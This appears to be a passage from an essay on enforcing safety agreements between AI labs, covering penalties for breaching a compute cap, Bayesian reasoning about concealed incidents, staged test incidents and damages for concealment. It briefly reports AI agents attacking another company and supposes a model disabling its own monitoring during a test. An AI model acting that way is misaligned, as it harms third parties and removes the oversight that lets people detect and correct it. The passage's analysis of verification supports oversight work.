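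A better first response would be to make the offending lab give up what it gained. The agreement could require the lab that used 21% for a quarter to stay below the limit by twice the excess in the next quarter, which would allow it only 3%. For an untested model, the agreement could require the company to suspend ordinary use within 24 hours of the auditor's provisional finding and dispute the finding afterwards. The company would then lose a few days' work if the finding was wrong. These responses need the offender's cooperation, so the labs would still need the threat of withdrawal in case it refused.

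Daley also recommends graduated consequences, beginning with measures such as more intensive inspection. Small penalties are easier to carry out than large ones. A lab that could respond to a minor breach only by leaving the agreement would probably do nothing, and its rivals would learn that minor breaches were safe.

### When a company reports no incidents

Incident reporting is difficult to verify because a company that has reported nothing may have had no incidents or may have hidden them. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab would conceal every serious incident, and that a typical lab has at least one serious incident in 30% of quarters. An honest lab would have a 24% chance (0.7^4) of reporting nothing for a year, while a lab that conceals every incident would certainly report nothing. After a year without reports, the rival should raise its estimate of the chance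 of concealment from 20% to 51%.

This would be unfair to an unusually safe lab, which would look guilty because it had fewer incidents. If the true rate for an honest lab were 5% a quarter, the same silence would raise the rival's suspicion only to 23%. Nobody yet knows the true rate, so a trusting company and a suspicious one could draw opposite conclusions from the same record.

Companies could make an absence of incident reports more informative in two ways. First, each could sign a monthly statement that none of the agreed types of incident had occurred. An employee or auditor who knew otherwise would then have a specific false statement to report. Second, an auditor could stage harmless incidents, say ten, without telling the staff responsible for reporting them. A company that usually reported only 80% of incidents would have about an 11% chance of reporting all ten. Reporting all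 ten would be fairly good evidence that a company usually reports more than 80%, provided it could not tell which incidents were staged.

Some incidents also leave evidence outside the company. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, and METR later investigated the agents' behaviour. A model that disabled its monitoring during an internal test might leave no trace that an outsider could find.

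The usual responses also need adjusting. If the other labs stopped reporting their own incidents in return, everyone would lose warnings. Immediate publicity could reveal an unfixed weakness to attackers. The other labs should first demand the technical facts, and inform the government if the danger extends beyond the companies.

Damages could work better here than for the compute cap, because the gain from hiding an incident is usually smaller. If concealment saved a company $100 million in delays and bad publicity, and exposure cost it a net $400 million, a detection probability above 20% would make hiding the incident unprofitable. The penalty should apply to concealment rather than to the incident itself, so that a company risks less by reporting promptly than by staying silent.
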